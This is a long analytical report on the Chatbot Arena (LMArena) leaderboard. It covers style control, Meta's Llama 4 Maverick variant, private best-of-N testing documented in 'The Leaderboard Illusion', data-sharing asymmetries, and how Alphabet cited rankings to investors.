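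How much style matters also depends on the task. *VisionArena* (2024), a study of votes on questions about images, found that style mattered most when people asked for a caption. Two captions can both be reasonable, which leaves voters little besides style to choose by. In *Copilot Arena* (2025), where programmers choose between pieces of code, controlling for length and response time hardly changed which group each model fell into.

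An average coefficient also hides differences between voters. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 frequent voters in the Arena's 2023 data. With the Bradley–Terry model, the average correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one was only 0.04, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Noise surely explains some of this low figure, since each person had submitted an average of 59 different prompts and the data covered 20 models. With Elo ratings calculated from the same votes, the correlation was 0.43, which is still low enough that many voters could dislike the long answers that the average voter rewards.

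### Whether the adjusted ranking is more accurate

On the French site in July 2026, style control moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. That many people would find the adjusted order more believable is weak evidence for it, because they would be judging by what they already thought of the models.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with tests that don't depend on votes. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Across 38 models, the unadjusted French ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. Removing the effect of formatting lowered it to 0.70, and also removing the effects of length and language features lowered it to 0.64. Removing the effect of formatting lowered the correlation on all seven tests, but each drop was small enough to be due to chance.

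The results don't support treating an adjusted score as a model's "true" quality. If style only distracted voters from quality, adjusting for it should have brought the ranking closer to these tests. The samples are too small to rule out a modest improvement, and the tests don't measure everything that makes an answer useful. Better models may also organise their answers better, in which case style control removes some of what voters were right to reward. The adjusted ranking is still useful for estimating how a model would do without an advantage in length and layout.

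### The default since May 2025

Style control was optional for about its first nine months, so a company could quote its unadjusted rank and leave out the adjusted one. A copy of the leaderboard from early 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, shows the adjusted rank in a second column. xAI's Grok-3 preview is first on that copy, with 1404 points, but third with style control.

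Since May 2025, the text leaderboard has shown the adjusted ranking by default. The Arena also publishes adjusted and unadjusted rankings for questions about images, web search and documents. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, the main ranking still included any votes a model had gained through length and formatting.

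## Spring 2025: Llama 4 and the practice of publishing the best-scoring version

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 as two models that anyone could download. In its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta wrote that the larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, had a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and that "an experimental chat version" of it had scored 1417 on the Arena. This score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of GPT-4o, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

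Researchers then found a note in the small print of Meta's documentation showing that the company had put a version "optimized for conversationality" on the Arena and released a different one. Meta's sentence about performance and cost had therefore combined the running cost of one model with the votes for another. Simon Willison told The Verge that second place had really impressed him and that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print. He called the score "completely worthless to me", since he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

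OpenAI and xAI had also cited scores for versions other than the ones they launched, but both described those as earlier versions of the same product, whereas Meta had made a separate version with a different aim.

### Second place and 32nd place

Two days after the launch, the Arena's organisers wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the downloadable Maverick to the site (Willison, 2025).

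The published battles include the prompts, the answers and the votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the test version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers than its opponents and often used emoticons. A reader's comment in the newsletter thezvi turned this style into instructions for winning on the Arena, which began "Start by praising the user." The downloadable Maverick came 32nd when the Arena ranked it.

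Length and formatting probably explain only a small part of this difference. The Decoder reported that style control lowered the test version from second place to fifth, still far above 32nd. Meta may have improved the content of the answers, or changed things that style control doesn't measure, such as tone. When Chen and colleagues controlled for tone and emoji, the test version also moved down, but the effects they measured were small. The 2,000 battles can't show what caused the difference, because the downloadable Maverick wasn't on the site when people voted in them.

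### Meta's explanation and the Arena's rules

Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that the one it had used was a "chat optimized version" that "also performs well on LMArena". Meta denied a more serious rumour, that it had trained Llama 4 on the questions used in standard tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, wrote that "we would never do that". He blamed the uneven quality users had noticed on software that still needed to be stabilised.

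The Verge judged that Meta had not explicitly broken the Arena's rules. After the launch, the organisers promised to update the rules but didn't say how. They have since said they always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the test version's second place.

Under the rules LMArena (2025) published in September, a model can be ranked only if people can download it, use it in a widely available service, or reach it through an API with public prices and documentation. A company can still tune a version for voters if it also makes that version available. It may also choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The rules don't require this prompt to match the one in the company's own product, so a company could still make its model chattier on the Arena than elsewhere.

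### How researchers counted the secret versions

Later in April, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the experimental Maverick was one of many versions Meta had tried. They drew on 2 million battles and audited 243 models from 42 developers.

Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the Arena. They disclose this, and say that they began the study after one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in too few battles. They complained to the organisers in November 2024 and learned in the discussions that some companies were testing several private variants at once. Their ties to Cohere gave them a motive to find fault, but also data that outsiders lack, such as the prompts visitors sent to Cohere's models.

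The Arena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes, so from January to March 2025 the researchers ran a script that asked the models who they were. They assigned each unknown model to the company named in its answer. The script collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. The Arena discards such conversations, so the script should barely have affected the ranking.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main site, plus 16 more from Meta on the separate leaderboard for questions about images. It reports none from an academic laboratory, and another 14 models whose makers couldn't be identified.

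The counts are approximate because a few of Meta's variants identified themselves only once or twice, and models can be wrong about who made them. Several of the Arena's own experimental systems, for example, claimed to be ChatGPT, and the team recognised them only by their code names. Still, in its published reply, the Arena doesn't dispute the figures for Meta and Google.

Meta's variants also replied in different styles. One of the script's two questions was "Who are you? Respond with only your name and who trained you." Most of Meta's variants answered in a few words, such as "Llama, trained by Meta." A variant called "spider" began one answer with "A refreshingly direct question!", gave its name and maker, and added "That's it. No fluff." It then continued for about a hundred more words. The study doesn't identify the version that took second place, but spider's style resembles what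 readers found in the published battles.

The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't show that Meta picked its highest scorer. They treat the quick changes of lead in November 2024 as a further hint, because they think Google is unlikely to have taken first place twice in one week without testing several versions in parallel. Their argument is plausible but circumstantial. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta and refers instead to "one provider" that tested 27 variants before making public one that ranked second.

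### Choosing the best of 27

Best-of-N selection means testing N versions of a model and publishing only the one with the highest score. Suppose a company has 27 versions with an average Arena score of 1200 and a standard deviation of 20 points, which puts about two-thirds of them between 1180 and 1220. The best version would score about 1240, because the highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean.

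The first few versions bring most of the gain. With the same spread, the best of three would be about 17 points above the average, the best of ten about 31 and the best of 50 about 45. The study's appendix uses a simpler formula, the standard deviation times √(2 ln N), which gives 51 points for 27 versions. This formula is an approximation for very large N, so it overstates the gain for so few versions.

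Publishing only the best-scoring of many versions can put a company ahead of a stronger competitor. For example, one company's versions might average 1190 and a competitor's 1210, both with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the first company publishes the best of 27 and the second submits a single version without prior testing, their expected scores are 1230 and 1210. The company whose versions are weaker on average leads by 20 points, more than the 14- and 17-point leads that made news in August 2024. In practice, the second company would also run tests to choose its entry, so its disadvantage would be smaller if those tests predicted votes well.

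In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. The paper's list of findings also gives a gain of 100 points from 10 variants, which doesn't match the detailed account of the simulation and is apparently left over from an earlier version. LMArena correctly objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread of the scores arbitrarily and that the spread determines the result. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, and only the companies and the Arena know how much real variants differ.

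### Luck and real preference

A version can come first in a private test because voters like it more or because it had a lucky sample of votes. To separate these causes, the study's appendix models a measured score as the version's true score plus random error. For a model that faces equally strong opponents, the standard deviation of the error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points with 3,000 votes.

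The table applies this to the best of 27 versions, each with 3,000 votes. A version's "true" score is the score it would reach with unlimited votes.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Expected lead over the average version | Part due to luck | Part that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical versions) | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 20 | 42 | 4 | 38 |

If the versions are nearly the same, the winner's lead is mostly luck and disappears as new people vote, but if they differ a lot, most of the lead is real and remains.

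The study and LMArena largely agree on how much luck can raise the best score among identical versions of a model. For 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, the study's formula gives a gain of about 18 points and an exact calculation gives about 14. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests after 3,000 votes, and notes that the gain shrinks towards zero as votes come in. But companies often announce a rank soon after launch, when a model has few votes. At 1,000 votes, the minimum in the Arena's rules, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 22 points above their true score.

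They do disagree about the part of a gain that lasts. The organisers argue that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies to find their best model "is a good thing". This argument is strong when a company releases the version that won, because its customers then get a model that voters preferred, with an accurate score.

But the argument holds only if votes are a good guide to usefulness. If a company's 27 versions differ mainly in length, tone and layout, choosing by votes means choosing the style that visitors prefer. The argument also doesn't apply to Llama 4, because Meta released a different version from the one that earned the score.

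### Two live tests

The Cohere team tried selection on the Arena itself in March 2025. They submitted the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names, without telling the organisers they were identical. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The team also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had done well on different internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

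The error ranges are wide, around ±21 points for the identical models, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap between them. With errors of this size, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. LMArena makes the same objection and also complains that the researchers left out the error ranges it had sent them. The current version of the paper includes them.

The ranges of the two larger models also overlap, but here the difference is probably real. If the errors are independent, the gap is 38 points, give or take about 34. This suggests that voters can noticeably prefer one serious release candidate to another, though one pair of models is not enough to estimate a typical spread.

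The identical pair shows that a company could have gained four places by chance if it had submitted one model twice and published only the better result.

### Who gets the Arena's data

Private tests also give companies data. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt that visitors send to that model, and the Arena also shares the conversations from private tests. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its own battles. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

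Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights but restrictive licences together received 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. (Each battle sends the same prompt to two models, so several companies may hold the same data.)

One reason is that the Arena shows some models far more often than others. On 31 January 2025, an unreleased Google model called "enigma" was in 52 of the 152 battles the script collected. On 28 February, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preview was in 34 of 100. The highest daily share for the small company Reka was 3.3%.

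These comparisons exaggerate the differences somewhat, because the researchers used each company's highest share on any day. Google had 18 models and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances of an unusually high figure, which is the same flaw as in best-of-N selection. Even so, a third of the day's battles is far too many for sampling error to explain.

LMArena replies that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a free website, but the practice also gives highly ranked companies more data, which could help them keep their rank.

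Open models also disappear somewhat more often than proprietary ones. The study found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, while the Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. By the study's count, the Arena had officially or silently retired about 88% of the restricted-licence models and 89% of the open-source ones, compared with 80% of the proprietary models. Some retirements are unavoidable because companies stop offering old models.

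Retirement can also distort the scores of the models that remain. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one model's chance of beating another stays constant, but the Arena's visitors have gradually asked more about mathematics and coding and have used more languages. A retired model keeps a score based on the older prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the rank of all four. The researchers invented the win rates, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how large it is on the Arena.

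### Training on Arena prompts

A company could use this data to prepare for the next month's battles, because prompts recur. In 197,217 conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, on average about 20% of each month's prompts duplicated or closely resembled others. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. According to the study, the Arena already removes duplicate prompts as a safeguard, which should make such preparation less useful.

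To measure the value of the data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on training sets of equal size. Material from Arena battles made up 0% of one set, 30% of another and 70% of the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection for instruction following, mathematics, coding and various languages.

They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors. An AI model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with one from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

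| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. Under the Arena's scoring formula, the change in win rate would be worth about 200 points, several times the selection effect in the study's simulation.

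LMArena objects to this experiment because no people voted in it. The researchers answer that ArenaHard's ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. That correlation was measured on models that other developers had already built, and it might not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of prompt.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from using Arena data specifically. Training on conversations with users of some other chatbot might have helped nearly as much, but the team didn't test that. MMLU is a narrow check, since a model can get better at explaining or writing without knowing more facts. The team also didn't report the length or formatting of the answers, so we don't know whether training on Arena data made the model wordier.

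The study also does not show that large companies trained on Arena prompts, though the authors think it likely. They add that a company could benefit from the prompts without training on them, for example by using them to decide how much mathematics or casual chat to put into its training data.

### The Arena's other answers

In their first response to the study, posted on X, the organisers said that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, and that this prevented companies from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing". Willison was disappointed that they did not address the point he found most interesting, which was that a company can look at the scores of dozens of versions, release the one that did best and leave the others unpublished.

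LMArena says it used to list a newly released model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of the private test. The votes that helped a company choose a version could therefore also count towards that version's public score, so the score could include the luck that helped get it chosen.

Singh and colleagues called private testing of several variants an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. But it also promised to "explicitly state" in future that every company may test multiple variants, which the earlier rules had evidently not made clear.

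In response to claims of favouritism, the Arena's organisers said that large companies submit more models because they develop more, and that the Arena tries to meet every request it has capacity for, The Decoder reported. The organisers added that they tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. That comparison leaves out Google, which had at least 10, and Meta, which had about 43. "The Leaderboard Illusion" says that Cohere had never used private variants before it submitted some for the study. The Arena may well have been willing to test any developer's variants, but developers could ask only if they knew that private testing was available.

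LMArena and the study disagree about open models' share of the leaderboard partly because they define "open" differently. LMArena says the study puts the share at only 8.8%, when the true figure is 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The study reports models with restrictive licences, such as Meta's Llama, separately, and the two groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

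### Which recommendations the Arena adopted

The study ends with five recommendations. The table compares them with the rules that LMArena published in September 2025.

| Recommendation | Rule since September 2025 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score and allow no withdrawals | Companies receive private results and may withdraw a variant during the test | No |
| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | Any company may test several, as far as the site's capacity allows | No |
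| Retire equal shares of proprietary, restricted-licence and open-source models | The Arena may retire a model if it is unavailable, outdated, or worse than cheaper ones | No |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Models appear more often if their score is uncertain, but also if it is high | Partly |
| Publish a full list of retired models | The Arena keeps a public list | Yes |

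The Arena also made a change that the study had not asked for. It first planned to label a score "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the label once 2,000 people had voted after the release. The September rules extend the label, now called "preliminary", to any model with votes from before its release, however many variants the company tested. But they require "enough" new votes to remove it, rather than a fixed number.

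Fresh votes remove only the part of a lead that is due to luck. A limit of three variants would also reduce the part that lasts. If the variants' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the limit would cut the expected gain from about 40 points to 17.

The organisers have a reason to resist full publication. Companies use private tests to try out unfinished models, and some would probably stop if every poor result became public. Publishing only the number of variants a company had tested would do it much less harm, and the study also recommended that companies disclose this number. The Arena's rules don't require them to, so someone who sees a new model in first place can't tell whether the company tested one version or 27.

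## 2025 to 2026: the rank in earnings calls, fundraising and share prices

Investors usually learn less about a first-place ranking than visitors to the Arena do. In April 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that Gemini 2.5 Pro had "debuted at number one on the Chatbot Arena by a significant margin". Pichai (2025) did not give the model's score, the number of votes or the size of the margin. Even with a 40-point lead, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been expected to win only about 56 of every 100 votes against the second-placed model.

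Pichai was speaking on the earnings call of Alphabet, Google's parent company, where executives present quarterly results and take analysts' questions. Alphabet makes a good test case because it competes for first place, its shares trade publicly, and it reports every quarter on how much people use its models.

### Nine calls, two of which named the Arena

The table lists what Pichai said about the quality of Google's AI models in his prepared remarks on nine calls.

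| Call | Claim about the models | Arena named? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | "Industry-leading" capabilities | No |
| February 2025 | Models "consistently top industry leaderboards" | No |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro first "by a significant margin" | Yes |
| July 2025 | Leading results in "nearly every major benchmark" | No |
| October 2025 | Models "among the very best in class" | No |
| February 2026 | First on the text, vision and image-to-video boards | Yes |
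| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro "continues to push the frontier" | No |
| July 2026 | A cybersecurity model "at the frontier" | No |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon first on the Artificial Analysis index | No |

In October 2024, when Google had no first place on Arena to report, Pichai (2024) said developers' calls to Gemini had grown nearly 14-fold in six months.

After naming the Arena in April 2025, Google went back to broader claims. In July, Alphabet (2025) told investors about benchmarks in general and a gold-medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In October, Pichai (2025) cited no ranking.

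Pichai cited the Arena again in the Q4 earnings call in February 2026, claiming that Google led three of its boards: text, vision (questions about images) and image-to-video (clips made from a still picture). He called the site LMArena, although it had changed its name a week earlier. He didn't say which Google models led, or how Google ranked on the other boards, such as web development.

A ranking of this kind did not come up in either of the next two calls. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) listed agents and "agentic coding", in which a model does programming tasks largely by itself, among the company's next goals. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) talked mostly about users, cloud sales and how much text Google's models process.

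In October 2026 he announced another first place, this time on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests. Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 59 points, according to the Chinese transcript in 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Carbon had no Arena rank yet, and most customers couldn't use it because Google was offering it first to selected cybersecurity teams.

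A quarter without a mention doesn't prove that Google had fallen behind on the Arena. Pichai had a few sentences for the subject and could pick whichever measure looked best. This is best-of-N selection again, with rankings in place of model variants. Suppose six companies have equally good models and there are ten independent leaderboards. Each company then has an 84% chance of leading at least one of them:

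1 − (5/6)^10 = 0.84

Real leaderboards overlap in what they measure, which lowers the chance. But an investor who hears about one first place still needs to know how many lists the company could have chosen from.

### Did the rank bring in developers?

Pichai said outright only once in these remarks that rankings win customers. In February 2025, he followed his sentence about leaderboards with "That's why more than 4.4 million developers are using our Gemini models today". The number had doubled in six months, but he gave no evidence that the rankings were the reason. On the same call he announced that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, would go on general release the next day, and developers may well have cared more about speed and price.

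In April he cited the Arena result and, almost alongside it, growth of over 200% in active users of Google's developer tools since the beginning of the year. But Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro only in March, so much of the growth came before anyone could have seen that model in first place.

First place in the spring appears to have made little difference to how fast Gemini gained developers. The number who had built something with it seems to have doubled in the six months before the February call and roughly doubled again in the five and a half months after it, reaching nine million by July 2025.

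The two counts may not measure the same thing. The February figure covered developers who "are using" Gemini, while the July figure covered those who "have now built" with it, which can include people who tried it once and left. A year later Alphabet reported more than nine million developers building each month, which is a stricter definition. Outsiders can't use these numbers to test Pichai's explanation.

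### One analyst's use of the leaderboard

Some investors' advisers paid attention to the Arena. On 5 February 2025, the day after Pichai mentioned leaderboards without naming them, Morningstar's analyst Malik Ahmed Khan wrote in *Alphabet Earnings* (Khan, 2025) that Alphabet had three of the top five models on Chatbot Arena, after struggling to reach the top tier for most of 2024. In the same note, he raised his estimate of the value of an Alphabet share by about 8%, from $220 to $237.

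Khan attributed the higher estimate to strong fourth-quarter sales and to the faster growth he expected from Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI models. The leaderboard wasn't a reason for the increase. He mentioned it further down, as one piece of evidence that Alphabet was no longer behind in AI, and put more weight on the 4.4 million developers and on a 20-fold increase in the use of Google's platform for building AI products.

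The rank had at most an indirect effect on Khan's valuation. It made Google's models look competitive, which made it easier to believe that developers would keep coming, and that belief supported his forecast for Google Cloud. Khan put no dollar value on any of these steps. His forecast also depended on computing capacity, which no leaderboard measures. Google Cloud was short of it and couldn't meet the demand it already had.

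### Nano Banana

Google's image model Nano Banana is the strongest apparent link between the Arena and new customers. Visitors to the Arena could try it in August 2025, before its release, and the public kept using its code name afterward. The Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by the October earnings call, by which time Pichai was calling the model a "viral sensation".

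TecnoAndroid's *Google Gemini raggiunge 650 milioni di utenti* (2025) credits Nano Banana with more than 23 million new users and calls its contribution to the Gemini app's growth decisive, but the site's own figures don't really support that. 23 million is about 8% of the 300 million users the app had gained since March, and about 12% of the 200 million gained since July. The true number could be higher than 23 million, but the model would have had to attract over four times as many people to explain even half of the growth since July.

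Google could also introduce people to Gemini through phones and other devices, without relying on a leaderboard. In April it had said it was replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on mobile devices, and that tablets, cars, headphones and watches would follow later in the year. In August it launched its Pixel 10 phones, with a chip designed to run Gemini.

The preview was probably useful publicity, as OpenAI's code-named tests had been in 2024. But it showed people the model as well as a rank. Many of the 23 million must have come because they saw other people's pictures and wanted to make their own, so Nano Banana might have spread just as fast if it had ranked second.

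Pichai said in April 2026 that Nano Banana 2 had reached one billion images in nearly half the time the original took. This suggests that audience size matters a good deal, since by then the app had far more users who could try a new image model on the day it appeared.

### Usage grew with and without a first place

Alphabet's later earnings calls allow a rough comparison between quarters. API tokens are the pieces of text that customers' software sends to and receives from Google's models.

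| Call | Arena lead cited? | Gemini app users | API tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | No | 650 million a month | 7 billion |
| February 2026 | Yes | 750 million a month | 10 billion |
| April 2026 | No | – | 16 billion |
| July 2026 | No | 950 million a month | 22 billion |
| October 2026 | No | 1 billion | nearly 32 billion |

API traffic grew by about 43% before the February call, 60% before the April one and around 40% before each of the last two. Leading three boards may have contributed to the 60% growth. But customers were also still moving to Gemini 3, the model behind much of Google's success that winter, which had come out only in the second half of the previous quarter. They would probably have moved even if it had ranked second.

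The Gemini app's figures suggest the opposite. It gained 200 million users in the quarter when Google released Nano Banana, but only 100 million in the next, when Google launched Gemini 3 and took the lead on the three boards. Pichai said, however, that each user was using it significantly more.

Token counts are also an awkward measure of popularity, because a model that writes longer answers or works longer on each task uses more tokens for the same number of customers.

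Usage figures from the launch of Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 are also an unreliable measure of demand. Kantrowitz reports in *Sundar Pichai*, an interview with Google's chief executive, that people used nearly 25 trillion tokens of Argon in its first 72 hours, about three times as many as with Gemini 3. Google's API traffic had more than quadrupled over the year, however, so Argon's launch was smaller relative to total traffic. Google was also short of computing capacity and might have sold more with enough of it.

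Twenty-five trillion tokens over 72 hours is about 5.8 billion a minute. If the two figures count the same kind of traffic, Google's newest and most advertised model accounted for less than a fifth of the API total. In July Pichai had said there was "tons of demand" for the cheaper Flash models because of their balance of performance and cost. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* (2026) asked how much a top model still mattered to Google's everyday business, and guessed "probably less so" for most daily uses.

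### Why a launch can't show what the rank is worth

A new model, its price, its test results and often its Arena rank reach customers within a few days of each other. Argon launched with test results that put it ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models in coding, mathematics, science and office work. A customer who switched to Argon that week may have read those results, tried the model, or received it as an upgrade. Alphabet's usage figures don't separate these reasons, so they don't isolate the effect of the rank.

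Researchers usually look for such an effect in share prices with an event study. It compares a share's movement in a short period around a piece of news with the movement expected from the rest of the market over the same period. An event study of the Arena would need a change of rank that did not coincide with other news.

A few days have been suitable, such as those in November 2024 when Google reached first place with experimental models. Carbon is another candidate, because it appeared on the Arena about two weeks after Google announced it on 28 October 2026.

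A handful of days is too few to show whether taking first place moves a company's share price. Suppose Alphabet's shares normally move up or down by about 1.5% a day for unrelated reasons, and taking first place adds 0.5%. The average move over n first-place days has a standard error of 1.5%/√n, so it would take at least 36 of those days for the effect to be twice the standard error, the usual threshold for telling it from chance. Few companies have taken first place that often without launching something on the same day.

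Code-named tests also make the Arena's effect on share prices harder to measure. If people suspect that an anonymous model winning battles is Google's, some investors may buy shares before the official ranking appears. The shares would then hardly move on the day of the ranking, even though the Arena had affected their price.

### Alphabet's shares and its place on the leaderboard

Alphabet's shares often moved in the opposite direction to its standing on the Arena, though this observation does not come from a proper event study. In February 2025, Alphabet had three of the top five models, but its shares fell after the earnings call. Khan thought investors were disappointed by Google Cloud, whose growth had slowed from 35% to 30%.

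For part of 2025, investors thought Alphabet was seriously behind its rivals and pushed down its share price, according to Avaz's *AI ulaganja donose rast i povjerenje Wall Streeta*, an article based on Reuters reporting. Alphabet's Gemini 2.5 Pro entered the Arena in first place that same year, so anyone who judged the AI race by the leaderboard would have come to a different view.

By February 2026 opinion had reversed, and Wall Street regarded Alphabet as a leader. The change followed the release of Gemini 3. Reuters reported that the model had impressed users and that Alphabet's spending on AI had begun to bring in revenue. Gemini 3 had also done well on the Arena, but Reuters did not give that as a reason for the change. Cloud sales had grown by 48% in the quarter, which helped Alphabet justify a plan to spend between $175 billion and $185 billion in 2026, mostly on computing capacity.

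Alphabet's shares fell about 9% between late April and the July earnings call. iDNES.cz's *Alphabet ve druhém čtvrtletí téměř zečtyřnásobil zisk, tržby překonaly odhady* attributes the fall to worries about delays to Gemini, the departure of prominent managers and pressure from regulators. The shares were still up almost 11% for the year.

On 28 October 2026 Alphabet announced Carbon and its first place on the Artificial Analysis index, and Alphabet's shares fell the same evening. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reported an 8.7% drop in after-hours trading, while Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) reported a drop of 7% at first and later more than 11%. Search revenue and operating profit had both missed analysts' forecasts, and the company had spent $9.1 billion more in cash than its business brought in.

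Other news outweighed any value investors saw in the announcement that evening. But the shares might have fallen further without Carbon, so the drop doesn't prove that first place was worthless.

Those results also suggest that better AI does not always bring higher revenue. People were making far more searches in AI Mode, where Gemini answers directly, but Alphabet's management acknowledged that these searches currently earned less and gave this as one reason why search revenue had grown more slowly.

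### Coding, agents and revenue in 2026

By the summer of 2026, investors were asking about skills that the Arena's main text leaderboard hardly measures, such as programming. Alphabet reported strong results in July, with cloud revenue up 82% when analysts had expected about 67%, but Pichai still had to answer for Google's weakness in programming. He said there were "areas where we have acknowledged we need to improve" and gave coding and agentic coding as an example. He also said that the next generation of leading models would need "much larger base models", and that Google was training Gemini 4 for this purpose.

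According to Nigam in *Is Google losing the AI race?*, investors cared because developers and large companies had quickly adopted Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two products in which a model writes and changes software on its own, while Google had postponed Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google reportedly delayed the model because it fell short of the company's expectations in coding and autonomous work.

Customers can check coding work by running the program, and they can predict how much money an agent is worth if it saves a programmer half a day. Most prompts on the Arena have nothing to do with coding, so a company could win most battles there and still lose the coding customers, who spend the most.

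OpenAI, by contrast, was bringing in tens of billions of dollars a year in August 2026, when its best model ranked 18th on the Arena's text leaderboard. The low rank evidently didn't stop people from paying for its products, though it might have cost OpenAI some sales. Revenue can also lag behind quality, because subscribers keep paying out of habit and businesses sign long contracts.

Google's lead over OpenAI on the Arena hadn't brought it the larger audience either. Avaz compares the Gemini app's 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025 with the more than 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's Sam Altman had reported for ChatGPT in October. ChatGPT's monthly total must have been higher still, since it includes everyone who used it in any week of the month.

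Alphabet can also earn money from models that beat its own. Its cloud business sells access to Anthropic's Claude, and in October 2025 Pichai told investors that Anthropic planned to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. If a company chooses Claude because it ranks above Gemini, some of what it pays may still go to Google. Alphabet's revenue is therefore a poor measure of what its rank is worth, and a fall down the leaderboard would probably hurt Alphabet less than it would hurt a company that sells only its own models.

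Pichai nevertheless told Kantrowitz that Google was giving up short-term cloud revenue so that its researchers had enough computing power to compete for the best model. He said the benefit was an early view of what new models can do, which helps Google plan its products. He didn't mention any leaderboard in making this argument.

### Raising money for data centres

In June 2026 Alphabet raised $49.6 billion by selling new shares, according to iDNES.cz, and another $20.3 billion by issuing bonds. The share sale was to pay for more AI infrastructure. On the last earnings call before it, Pichai told investors that cloud revenue had grown 63%, that Google had more than $460 billion in unfilled orders, and that its models were processing 16 billion tokens a minute. He had last mentioned the Arena in February.

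Investors wanted evidence that the spending would pay off, and some thought even Alphabet's usage figures were too weak to show it. Marek Pokorný, an analyst at the investment firm Portu, told the Czech news agency ČTK that the important question was how much Alphabet had paid for its results. In the second quarter, Alphabet invested about 37.5% of its revenue, up from about 23% a year earlier, and its investment exceeded its operating profit for the first time.

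Pokorný called the order backlog, the 950 million Gemini users and the 22 billion tokens a minute impressive. But he saw them as signs of a possible future return, because Alphabet had yet to earn most of the money. He was also cautious about the growth in cloud revenue, since the full cost of the equipment behind it will appear in the company's accounts only in later years.

An Arena rank is weaker evidence than any of these figures. A user has at least opened the app, and a cloud customer has signed a contract, but someone who votes for Gemini on the Arena has paid Google nothing and may never use Gemini again.

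## 2025 to 2026: the leaderboard becomes a business paid by the companies it ranks

Visitors to the Arena vote for free, and since September 2025 AI companies have paid the Arena to analyse those votes. OpenAI, Google and xAI all use this analysis and compete for first place. By June 2026 the business was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year.

### From a research project to a $3.1 billion company

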